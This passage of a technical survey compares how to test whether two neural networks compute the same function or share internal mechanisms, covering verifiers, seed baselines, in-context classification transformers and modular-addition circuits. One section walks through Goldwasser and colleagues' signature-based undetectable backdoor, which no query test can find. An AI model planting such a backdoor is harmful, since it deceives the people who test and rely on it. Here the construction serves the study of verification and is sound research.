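A proof can still be useful for a small region around one input. If one verifier run proves that $f$ outputs "cat" for every input in the region, and another proves the same for $g$, the networks agree everywhere in it. Their weights need not be similar. Repeating this for many test images gives the share of images around which agreement is proved. One can then compare that share between seed pairs and cross pairs. A timeout must count as "not proved", so a low share may reflect a weak verifier and not a real difference.

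This share could depend heavily on the seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied how often a verifier can prove that small changes to an input leave a network's answer unchanged, and found that this rate varied greatly among networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, but for the Mars Frost dataset the correlation between test sets was as low as 0.31. One pair of networks and one set of images are therefore not enough to estimate the share.

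Even a successful proof usually assumes exact arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that current equivalence verifiers, including theirs, offer no rigorous guarantee against rounding errors. When run, the networks could therefore differ slightly more than the proof allows.

### Differences that no efficient test will find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone can hide a difference so well that testing will not reveal it. Their construction uses digital signatures, in which a secret key produces a signature for a message and a public key checks it. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody can forge a valid signature in any practical amount of time without the secret key.

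Given a network $f$, an attacker builds $g$ to work as follows.

1. It reads a message and a signature from fine details of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values.
2. It checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, it gives an answer of the attacker's choice. Otherwise it gives the same answer as $f$.

The attacker can add a valid signature to almost any input with changes too small to notice. Anyone else who found an input on which $f$ and $g$ differ would have forged a signature. An efficient test that only queries the networks therefore has a negligible probability of finding a difference, even if it chooses each input based on earlier answers.

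The two networks would almost never disagree on ordinary data, yet they are not top-label equivalent. A correct verifier with access to the weights could never certify a region that contains a signed input, but it might time out. Inspecting the weights might expose the signature check. However, for one training method, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor that, under a further cryptographic assumption, even someone with the weights and the training data cannot efficiently detect.

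The theorem concerns deliberate sabotage, and it gives no reason to think that an ordinary change of seed or training recipe would produce such a difference. It matters most when the second network comes from a supplier the tester doesn't trust, because no amount of querying can then rule out a hidden difference, and the tester needs control over how the network was trained.

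## A complete test on two kinds of transformer

In *Layerwise Dynamics for In-Context Classification in Transformers*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) ran a single test on small transformers that combined outputs, gradients, a seed baseline and a mismatched-input control. The paper is the April 2026 preprint of *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, the study that extracted an algorithm from the weights of a constrained transformer.

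### The task and the two recipes

The transformers learn from labelled examples in the prompt without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Each prompt contains 64 examples, and each example is a list of seven numbers with one of three labels. To create a task, the experimenters draw a random direction $w_k$ for every class and give each example $x_i$ the class whose direction fits it best:

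$$c_i = \arg\max_k\, w_k \cdot x_i.$$

The transformer receives the examples and their labels but not the directions. The last item in the prompt, the query $x_{\text{test}}$, has no label, and the transformer returns three logits for it. The classes have no gap between them, so some examples lie very close to a boundary. Training uses 8,192 new prompts at each of 20,000 steps, about 164 million in all, so memorising answers would not help.

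Both kinds of transformer consist only of attention layers, which update every item in the prompt by adding a weighted combination of the labelled examples. The *unconstrained* transformer (U) trains in the ordinary way. The *symmetrised* transformer (S) has the same architecture, but during training every layer works on a shuffled copy of its input:

$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(Z_\ell P_\ell)\,P_\ell^\top.$$

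$Z_\ell$ is the table of items and labels at layer $\ell$, and $P_\ell$ randomly reorders the seven features and, separately, the three classes. Multiplying by $P_\ell^\top$ restores the original order. Using a new shuffle for every layer and prompt forces the layer to treat all features alike and all classes alike, as the task does, whereas the weights could compensate for a fixed shuffle. After training, the shuffling hardly affects the result, so the experimenters evaluate the network without it.

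The purpose of the shuffling is to make the weights readable. Those of the symmetrised transformer form a regular pattern with only a few distinct values, from which Lutz and colleagues extracted a rule that repeats at every layer:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\alpha XX^\top + \gamma YY^\top\right), \qquad X \leftarrow X + \alpha' A X, \qquad Y \leftarrow Y + \gamma' A Y.$$

$X$ holds the examples' features, $Y$ holds their labels, and the four Greek letters are numbers learned for each layer. Lutz and colleagues explain in their plain-language summary for the conference ICML that the network compares examples by both their data and their labels, then moves related examples and the query towards the right class group. They call this a coupled mean shift and contrast it with gradient descent, a common explanation of in-context learning. They read the rule from the symmetrised transformer,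 so it describes ordinary transformers only if the unconstrained one follows it too.

### Three signals

Let $s(p)$ be the three logits that a transformer gives for the query in prompt $p$.

The **query gradient** is the input gradient with respect to the query alone:

$$G(p) = \nabla_{x_{\text{test}}}\, s(p).$$

It has three rows, one for each class's logit, and seven columns, one for each of the query's features.

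The **context-gradient sensitivity** measures how strongly the logit for class $c$ responds to a small change in the features of example $i$:

$$S_{c,i}(p) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\, s_c(p) \right\rVert_2.$$

With three classes and 64 examples, this gives 192 numbers. The measure resembles training-example influence, but the examples are in the prompt, and it measures the effect of slightly changing an example rather than removing it. It keeps only the length of each gradient, not its direction.

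The **prediction discrepancy** between networks $f$ and $g$ is the squared difference in the probability they give to the correct class $c_{\text{test}}$:

$$D(p) = \left(\pi_f(p) - \pi_g(p)\right)^2, \qquad \pi_f(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(s_f(p))_{c_{\text{test}}}.$$

If the first class is correct and one network outputs probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) while the other outputs (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the discrepancy is zero, although the networks disagree about the other two classes.

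For the two gradient signals, Lutz and colleagues flatten each table into a list and compute the Spearman and Pearson correlations between two networks' lists for the same prompt.

### Three comparisons

They apply every signal to three kinds of pair.

- **U–S, same prompt.** This is the cross pair, whose sameness is the question.
- **U–U, same prompt.** Two unconstrained transformers with different seeds give the seed baseline.
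- **One transformer, two prompts.** This is the mismatched-input control, with two prompts drawn independently.

The table gives the reported results, including further comparisons of outputs. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one set of probabilities that the other set explains.

| What they compared | Pair | Result | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query gradient | U–S, same prompt | Spearman above 0.95 | 10 |
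| Query gradient | U–U, same prompt | About the same as U–S | 10 |
| Context sensitivity | U–S, same prompt | Spearman about 0.8 | 10 |
| Context sensitivity | U–U, same prompt | About the same as U–S | 10 |
| Both gradient signals | One transformer, two prompts | Near 0 | 10 |
| Prediction discrepancy | U–S and U–U, same prompt | About equal | 10 |
| Correct-class probability, averaged over runs | U and S | $R^2$ above 0.96 | 5 |
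| Accuracy across many task settings | U and S | Indistinguishable | 5 |
| Correct-class probability | U and the extracted rule | $R^2$ about 0.9 | 5 |
| The same, with 30% of labels wrong | U and S | Close match | 3 |
| The same, with classes set by the nearest centre | U and S | $R^2$ above 0.95 | 5 |
| The same, with most labels missing | U and S | $R^2 = 0.92$ | 5 |

The gradient signals and the discrepancy are averages over 2,048 prompts. The query gradients show that small changes to the query would affect each class in almost the same way in U and S. The match is about as close as it is between two unconstrained transformers.

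The correlation of 0.8 between context sensitivities is not evidence that symmetrising changed which examples the transformer relies on, because changing the seed lowers the correlation just as much. Without that baseline, the 0.8 might be mistaken for a difference between the recipes. The prediction discrepancies likewise give no evidence that the recipes produce different outputs.

The accuracy comparison covers the widest range of conditions, with 2 to 16 layers, 8 to 40 examples and 6 to 18 features, but it is the weakest evidence because two models can be equally accurate and still give different outputs.

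The extracted rule matches the unconstrained transformers less closely than the symmetrised transformers do, leaving about 10% of the variation unexplained instead of 4%. The rule uses two numbers for each weight matrix. A version with three numbers matched about as well as the full symmetrised transformer, so most of the extra error came from the final simplification.

The last three rows compare only the outputs of transformers retrained on other tasks, so they don't show whether the query gradients or context sensitivities would match on those tasks.

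### What the two-prompt control rules out

If every transformer of this architecture responded most to the third feature whatever the prompt, or if a preprocessing step had enlarged that feature, the query gradients would correlate even between unrelated prompts. Lutz and colleagues included the control to check for this kind of fixed agreement, and the near-zero result rules it out.

However, almost any method that learns from the examples would pass. The class directions are random, so the right query gradient for one prompt is unrelated to the right one for another. The examples are also in random order, so the tenth example in one prompt is unrelated to the tenth in another. Fitting logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, separately to the two prompts would also give a score near zero.

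The control also misses effects of the architecture that depend on the prompt. Two untrained transformers might respond similarly to the same 64 examples, perhaps because unusually large examples affect both more. This agreement would vanish when the prompts differed, just as agreement that came from training would.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a case of this problem. They re-examined evidence that language models learn from a prompt the same way they learn from fine-tuning. One score was the cosine similarity between two changes in a model's attention outputs: the change from adding examples to the prompt and the change from fine-tuning on those examples. On four of five text-classification datasets, an untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one, even though the untrained model could not learn from a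 prompt. Running untrained versions of U and S on the same prompts would check for this problem and take almost no compute.

### Would a different good rule score as high?

Two good rules can have similar query gradients simply because both are good. A two-class version of the task, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and one true direction $w$, is simple enough to calculate. Consider a rule that averages the examples, with their signs reversed in the negative class, and scores the query by its product with that average:

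$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}}.$$

Apart from scale, this is also the result of one step of gradient descent on logistic regression, starting from zero weights. The query gradient is the average itself. With features drawn from a standard normal distribution, its component along $w$ is about $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. Chance variation in 64 examples adds a component of about $\sqrt{6/64} \approx 0.31$ in the six other directions. The cosine between the query gradient and the true direction is therefore about

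$$\frac{0.80}{\sqrt{0.80^2 + 0.31^2}} \approx 0.93.$$

A more accurate rule might reach 0.97. If the two rules' errors were independent, the cosine between their query gradients would average $0.93 \times 0.97 \approx 0.90$. It would probably be higher, because both rules learn from the same examples and will share some errors. The figures for three classes would differ somewhat, but a correlation of 0.95 between U and S is not strong evidence of a shared rule.

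Context sensitivity separates rules better than the query gradient does. For the averaging rule, the gradient with respect to example $i$ is $y_i x_{\text{test}}/n$, which has the same length for every example. A linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between classes, depends only on the examples near that boundary, so its sensitivity to most of the others is zero. These two rules could have nearly the same query gradient and completely different context sensitivities. The context-sensitivity correlation of 0.8 is therefore more informative about the rule than the query-gradient correlation of 0.95.

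The missing control is a comparison between the transformers and other good classifiers on the same prompts. Lutz and colleagues already fitted logistic regression and linear support vector machines to the examples in each prompt, and found that the transformers were about as accurate. The same comparison can be extended to the gradient signals in three steps.

1. Fit each classifier to the 64 examples in a prompt. For a linear classifier, the query gradient is just its table of weights.
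2. Nudge each feature of each example slightly, refit, and record how much the query's scores change. This gives the context sensitivities.
3. Correlate both signals with those of U, and compare the results with the U–S and U–U correlations.

Suppose logistic regression matched U with correlations of 0.94 on the query gradient and 0.3 on context sensitivity. The query gradient would barely distinguish the rules, but the context sensitivities would show that U and S share something that logistic regression lacks. If its correlation on context sensitivity were 0.8 instead, neither signal would support the claim that U and S share a rule.

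*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) set a precedent in regression, where the task is to predict a number, by comparing transformers with several fitting methods on the same data. The transformers agreed closely with ordinary least squares and significantly less with the alternatives, so the comparison could distinguish between good rules.

Gradient descent is a serious alternative for classification too. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) constructs softmax transformers in which each layer performs exactly one step of a rescaled form of gradient descent. With more layers, the result approaches the direction of the widest-gap boundary. The paper also proves that a layer trained to imitate one step of gradient descent, then applied repeatedly, learns this procedure. The construction shows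 that attention layers can implement such a rule, but not that ordinary training would find it.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) used the same kind of evidence to support a different rule, kernel gradient descent, which measures similarity between examples with a nonlinear function. It compared a trained attention layer with one step of this rule on 512 prompts with five classes, and the comparison included the cosine between query gradients. Both studies may be right about their own networks, but high agreement between query gradients isn't enough on its own to distinguish mean shift from gradient descent.

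The control would be more demanding if the prompts had fewer examples, or if the examples stayed fixed while the query varied. With eight examples instead of 64, the averaging rule's cosine with the true direction falls to about 0.7, so good rules can differ more. Varying the query helps because a linear classifier has the same query gradient for every query. The mean-shift rule's gradient generally changes, since its attention weights depend on the query.

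### What flattening can hide

Flattening each prompt separately is better than pooling all the prompts into one list, because prompts with large gradients would dominate the pooled correlation. But flattening mixes the classes together.

Suppose that in any competent network, each class's logit responds mainly to examples of that class. Sorting the 192 context sensitivities into "same class" and "different class" might then explain 80% of their variance. If it did, a Pearson correlation of 0.8 would mean, by the formula for removing class averages, that the networks don't agree on individual examples within the two groups. Spearman correlation can mislead in the same way.

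The two-prompt control would not reveal this, because changing the prompt also changes the labels. A better check is to keep the prompt fixed and shuffle one network's sensitivities within each row, swapping them only between examples with the same label.

Both gradient signals also use raw logits, so a shift common to all logits can change them. Subtracting the average of the three rows from each row of the query gradient removes this effect. For context sensitivity, the subtraction has to be done before taking the lengths.

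Finally, correlation ignores the scale of the gradients, as cosine similarity does. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), an earlier study that compared query gradients, measured both their cosine similarity and the length of their difference over 10,000 tasks. Adding that length to this test would reveal a difference in scale.

### Seeds and averaging

Ten unconstrained transformers form 45 seed pairs, enough for a reasonable baseline. But the design has no S–S comparison, and the two recipes may vary by different amounts between seeds. Suppose two symmetrised transformers typically had a context-sensitivity correlation of 0.98, and two unconstrained ones 0.80. If both recipes had the same average pattern, cross pairs should reach about $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.98} \approx 0.89$. A cross-pair correlation of 0.80 would then indicate a real difference, even though it equals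 the U–U baseline. The symmetrised transformers already exist, so measuring their baseline requires no more training.

Lutz and colleagues report the spread across runs but set no equivalence margin, so "about the same" is a judgement based on the averages rather than the result of an equivalence test. Resampling whole networks would give a confidence interval to compare with a margin.

The $R^2$ above 0.96 requires more caution because it compares the two recipes using averages over five runs. If the unexplained 4% were entirely seed variation, equally large in both recipes, the $R^2$ between two single transformers would be only about 0.82. That lower figure is the relevant one for anyone who wants to replace a single unconstrained transformer with a single symmetrised one.

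Averaging can also give the unconstrained transformers the symmetry that the other recipe imposes. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that the average prediction of infinitely wide networks respects a symmetry of the training data even when the individual networks do not. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extended this to networks of ordinary size. This result requires that the initial weights have a symmetric distribution and that the architecture not favour particular directions.

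The transformers here meet both conditions for reordering features or classes. The proof covers plain gradient methods, while Lutz and colleagues used the Adam optimiser. The argument still works because Adam applies the same formula to every weight, so reordering the features only reorders the updates. The result is exact only for an average over all possible seeds, so averaging five runs removes only part of the asymmetry. A direct test would reorder the features in a prompt and measure how much a single unconstrained transformer's answer changes.

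On prompts like those used in training, the evidence suggests that a symmetrised transformer resembles an unconstrained one about as closely as two unconstrained ones resemble each other. That is a good reason to study S to learn about U, but it is not yet enough to conclude that both use mean shift rather than some other good rule.

### From a pattern of results to the next test

The same design works for other networks. Where there is no prompt, training-example influence or feature attributions can replace context sensitivity. For example, *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared a language model's predictions after reading examples with its predictions after training on them. These cross pairs overlapped consistently less than the baseline pairs, which were predictions from the same examples in two different orders. The table gives the conclusion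 each pattern of results allows and the next test to run.

| Result | Conclusion allowed | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Cross pairs agree less than seed pairs from either recipe | The recipes differ on these inputs | Find the inputs with the largest differences, and check them on networks not yet used |
| Cross pairs match the seed pairs of one recipe, and nobody has measured the other | None about equivalence, because the second recipe may vary less | Measure the second recipe's seed baseline |
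| Outputs agree but gradients do not, while seed pairs agree on both | The networks match at the tested points but respond differently to small changes | Move the inputs in the directions where the gradients differ most, and compare outputs again |
| Outputs agree, but gradients agree in neither cross pairs nor seed pairs | The gradients are too variable to separate the recipes | Smooth the gradients, or compare averages over many seeds |
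| Gradients agree, and the mismatched-input control is also high | The agreement is not specific to the input | Subtract each network's average gradient, and compare untrained networks |
| Gradients agree and the mismatched-input control is low, but untrained networks agree as much on the same input | The architecture's response to the input may explain the agreement | Use a signal on which untrained networks disagree |
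| Gradients agree, but an equally good classifier with a different rule scores as high | Both networks solve the task, and they may use different rules | Choose inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers |
| Query gradients agree, but context sensitivities fall below the seed baseline | The networks respond alike to the query but depend on different examples | Remove the examples with the largest differences, and compare outputs |
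| Cross pairs and seed pairs do not differ significantly, but the confidence interval extends beyond the margin | Neither sameness nor difference | Train more networks |
| Cross pairs match both seed baselines within the margin, and all controls are low | The recipes are interchangeable on these inputs, as far as these signals can tell | Search for disagreements, and repeat the test on shifted data |

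## What the same function does and does not show about the internals

Even if two networks match within the seed baseline on every signal, an explanation of how one computes its answers may still not fit the other. Sun and Toneva showed this with transformers they built by hand, in which sorting a list and looking for duplicates can give the same answers. But those networks didn't learn their methods, so experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces such pairs.

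### Two ways to add around a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. They studied two of the networks closely, and both got every sum right. Model A had attention weights fixed at a constant, while Model B had ordinary attention.

In both networks, the embeddings of the numbers lie around circles. On one circle, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. The *Clock* algorithm adds the two angles, as one does when reading a clock. The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out which slice it falls in. Their logits for a candidate answer $c$ are

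$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

Both formulas give the highest logit to the correct answer. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is small when $a$ and $b$ are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For 0 + 29 with $k = 1$, it is about 0.03, so all the logits are close to zero. Model A compensates by combining circles with different values of $k$. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

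To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues defined *gradient symmetricity*. It is the cosine between a logit's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings, averaged over a set $S$ of 100 random triples:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \cos\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right).$$

The measure is the cosine between two gradients inside one network, one for each input embedding, so it works even when two networks have incompatible embedding spaces. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. The Pizza algorithm uses the embeddings only through their sum, so changing either one has the same effect. The Clock algorithm multiplies them, and for an ideal Clock with one circle the cosine is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages zero over all pairs.

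Two networks can have different gradients at the embeddings even if their outputs agree on every valid input. The 59² = 3,481 valid inputs are isolated points, and a gradient measures how the output changes as the embeddings move into the gaps between them. For example, if $x$ and $y$ can each be 1 or −1, the functions $xy$ and $(x+y)^2/2 - 1$ agree on all four combinations. But at (1, −1), the slopes in $x$ and $y$ are −1 and 1 for the first function and both 0 for the second.

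Models A and B agree only on labels. Zhong and colleagues also measured the fraction of the variation in the correct answer's logit that remains among pairs with the same difference $a-b$. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B, so comparing logits would have distinguished these networks without computing any gradients.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Pizza and the Clock are two different algorithms. They examined the signals entering the neurons after attention in a Pizza network and a Clock network released by Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons sharing a value of $k$, and the points filled a disc, which is the shape produced by adding the embeddings. A true Clock would produce a circle. They conclude that the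 Clock does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly finds that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers.

The ideal-Clock calculation supports this objection, since Model B's symmetricity, at 33%, is well above zero. But it is also far below the other network's 99%, so the two networks respond differently to changes in their embeddings. Whether they use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how detailed the description has to be, so anyone claiming that two networks share a mechanism should state the level of detail. There may also be other algorithms, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings.

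### Equal accuracy after different training histories

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether networks keep traces of what they learned first. Each pair of small convolutional networks started from identical weights. One network learned the handwritten digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned 5–9 and then 0–4. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, in the same sequence, for 10,000 updates.

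Mutlu counted a pair of networks as matched once both were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of 20 pairs matched. The two networks in these pairs still disagreed on 3.06% of test images, and their internal difference, defined as one minus the average CKA of two layers, was 0.139. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the internal difference was 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates, so more training on the same data had not removed it. An internal difference also appeared when the two early phases used the same ten digits, upright in one phase and rotated by 90 degrees in the other.

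The study shows that two networks can be about equally accurate and have different internals. This is a much weaker result than showing that two networks can compute the same function with different internals. After 10,000 updates, the average error rates were 1.40% and 1.52%, so the networks could disagree on at most 2.92% of images. They disagreed on 2.74%, so they made almost entirely different mistakes.

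The internal difference of 0.139 also has no baseline. Armenta's rescaled copies computed the same function as their originals, yet would have scored 0.06 to 0.10 on a similar scale. Comparing pairs of networks with the same training history but different seeds would show how much of the 0.139 comes from training history.

Mutlu also tested whether one training history had left less usable information about the digits, by freezing each network and training a linear classifier, called a probe, on one layer's activations. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the average accuracies differed by 0.09 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.22. The interval lies within the margin of ±0.5 points, so the probes pass a TOST equivalence test. With 50 examples per digit, the gap was 0.58 points and statistically significant.

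A low CKA therefore doesn't mean that either layer has lost the information, although the information may be easier to learn from a few examples in one layer than in the other. The equivalence is for the average over 20 pairs, where differences of opposite sign can cancel. Each probe is a new classifier, so its accuracy shows what information a layer contains, but not how the network's later layers use it.

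### Are the differences only a rotation?

Internal differences would matter less if they came only from a choice of coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that this is largely the case for transformers. The claim concerns the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. If $A_0$ and $A_N$ hold two networks' activations on the same text, McCann finds the rotation

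$$R = \arg\min_{O}\ \lVert A_N O - A_0\rVert_F,$$

where $O$ ranges over all rotations and reflections.

The main test uses a *sparse autoencoder*, which represents activations as a combination of a few learned features and then reconstructs them from those features. McCann trained one on the first network and applied it to the second, with and without the rotation. The score is explained variance, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation. McCann ran the test on a two-layer transformer that checks nested brackets and on nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters.

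| Measurement | Bracket transformer | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction without rotation, internal layers | Below 0 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Reconstruction after rotation | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of each feature's activity, without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of each feature's activity, after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The rotations looked random. On Pythia, their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. Weight symmetries should produce some arbitrariness of this kind.

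A control in the same paper weakens the evidence from the high reconstruction scores. Random noise with the same mean and covariance as the bracket transformer's activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. A high score after rotation may therefore show little more than that the rotation aligned the directions of greatest variation. The correlations of individual features are a more specific test, and on Pythia they recovered only to between 0.25 and 0.44.

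Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any rotation, at least 99% of features in Pythia's middle layers had a counterpart in the other network with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave best matches below about 0.2, so either this result or the finding of a random rotation needs another explanation.

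McCann's causal test gave worse results. It replaced each of the bracket transformer's ten components (attention heads and feed-forward layers) with its average output and recorded how much the loss rose. Before comparing networks, McCann aligned their weights by reordering, rescaling and rotating them. The effects in one network correlated with those in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69, below the threshold of 0.99 set in advance. Yet all the networks gave almost the same outputs, with an average KL divergence from the reference of at most 0.0002.

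McCann attributes this failure to the rotation, but a rotation can't explain it, because replacing a whole component with its average has the same effect on the loss in any coordinates. McCann also doesn't report rerunning the test after fitting the rotation to the activations. A better pairing of components might raise the correlations. If it didn't, these networks would be a good example of two networks that compute nearly the same function but divide the computation differently among their components.

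Bali and colleagues also found differences in language models that a rotation can't remove. They compared how much attention each head gives to each earlier token, which doesn't depend on the residual stream's coordinates. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of a retrained model. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, so different heads may add up to similar results.

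The random initial weights sometimes determine which circuit a network learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer transformer that can learn three competing circuits, each able to continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. The experimenters trained the model from several thousand random seeds to study how the initial weights affect which circuit becomes dominant. They identified the dominant circuit by keeping one circuit at a time and checking which gave the lowest loss.

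### Shared cores in different networks

Networks with different components may still share a small computation that the task depends on. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looks for directions in a layer's activations that both vary between inputs and affect the output. The method keeps the strongest components of $HJ^\top$, where $H$ holds the activations and $J$ holds the output's gradients with respect to them. The resulting *core* is sufficient if the network still works with only the core, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to chance.

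In three transformers trained on random sequences of four symbols, the core occupied three of the layer's 64 dimensions. Accuracy stayed at 74.8% with only the core and fell to 24–26% without it, about the 25% expected from guessing. The three cores were almost perpendicular to each other, but canonical correlation analysis, which ignores linear changes of coordinates, gave an average correlation of about 0.98. Some correlation appears even between random three-dimensional subspaces, whose first two correlations were 0.89 and 0.65 in a control. Only their third, 0.16, was clearly below the cores' 0.95.

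Schiffman also studied six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction in the activations largely controlled whether a singular or a plural verb was more probable. Reversing the activations along this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

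Any models that can tell singular from plural would correlate to some extent, so Schiffman removed the effects of the nouns' grammatical number, and the correlations remained positive. In a harder task, *indirect object identification*, a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should answer "Mary". With the effects of the correct answer, the other task variables and the sentence template removed, the three leading correlations between models' cores averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52, compared with 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 when the prompts were shuffled. The models therefore share something beyond the right answer, but the agreement is moderate, and this result from one task doesn't show whether it extends to the rest of what these models do.

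### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Working out a mechanism takes a lot of effort, so Sun and Toneva tried to test whether two networks share one without having to identify it. They compute their score, *congruity*, in the following steps.

1. Make a variant of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the task.
2. For each network, check whether its activations are closer to its own variant's than to the other network's, allowing for linear changes of coordinates.
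3. Repeat this $n$ times and count the cases, $s$, in which the variant is closer. The score is $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

Each round makes two comparisons. If the networks are interchangeable, each variant is closer about half the time, so $s/n$ and the score are both near 1. If the variants are always closer, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

Among 600 transformers with known procedures for detecting permutations, networks with the same procedure had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding. On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier work by other researchers, who had found different circuits in the two families.

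A high score is useful evidence that two networks use the same procedure, because the calibration shows that the measure can distinguish procedures. A low score is more ambiguous. A variant shares most of its weights with the original and may score higher for that reason alone. The two families also differ in architecture and training text, which could lower their score even if they used the same procedure. Scores for pairs of networks that differ only in random seed would help to separate these causes.

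The first step also requires knowing which parts of a network matter, and searches for circuits can give more than one answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that changing the inputs used in a search produced circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. Different circuit diagrams for two networks are therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms differ, unless repeated searches of one network produce diagrams that match each other more closely than the two networks' diagrams do.

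### What would justify transferring an explanation

An explanation of a network describes its intermediate steps. Comparing outputs and input gradients tests only how the networks respond to changes in the input. To apply an explanation of $f$ (such as one read from a symmetrised transformer) to $g$, we need evidence that changing the corresponding steps has the same effects in both networks.

1. Use one set of inputs to fit a map from $f$'s activations to $g$'s.
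2. Choose interventions whose effects the explanation predicts, such as removing a signal, reversing it or replacing it with its value from another input.
3. On new inputs, make each change in $f$ and the corresponding change in $g$, and compare both the direction and the size of the changes in output.
4. Repeat the comparison for seed pairs, and with a map fitted to mismatched inputs.

Schiffman comes close to showing that models share an internal step in indirect object identification. A linear formula predicted how a core at the final word responds when the experimenter swaps the core at the repeated name. Each model's own formula explained 77% of the response on average. A formula carried over from another model explained 60%, but none when the map between the models was shuffled. This is better evidence than any similarity between activations, because the formula predicts the effect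 of an intervention.

*Steering vectors*, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, would provide a similar test of McCann's rotation. Without rotation, these vectors did not transfer properly between Pythia models. McCann's post *Features of SAEs are universal* recommends rotating them first, but only predicts that this would improve transfer.

Two networks can respond identically to one intervention on their neurons and differently to another. Let $f$ store its input $x$ in one neuron and return that neuron's value. Let $g$ store $x$ in two neurons and return the larger value. Both functions return $x$. For $x = 3$, adding 5 to the first neuron changes the output to 8 in both networks. Setting that neuron to zero changes the output of $f$ to 0, but $g$ still returns 3 because its second neuron still holds 3. An experimenter who only increased the first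 neuron would wrongly conclude that $g$ also depends on it alone.

In all six of Schiffman's language models, reversing a core at the final word made the model choose the wrong name almost every time, which suggests that the core carries the answer. Yet removing that core left the models' ability to choose the right name largely intact. Performance fell towards chance only when Schiffman also removed a second core, at the repeated name. Tests of whether an explanation transfers from one network to another should therefore remove parts as well as reverse them, and should remove several at once wherever one part could plausibly back up another.
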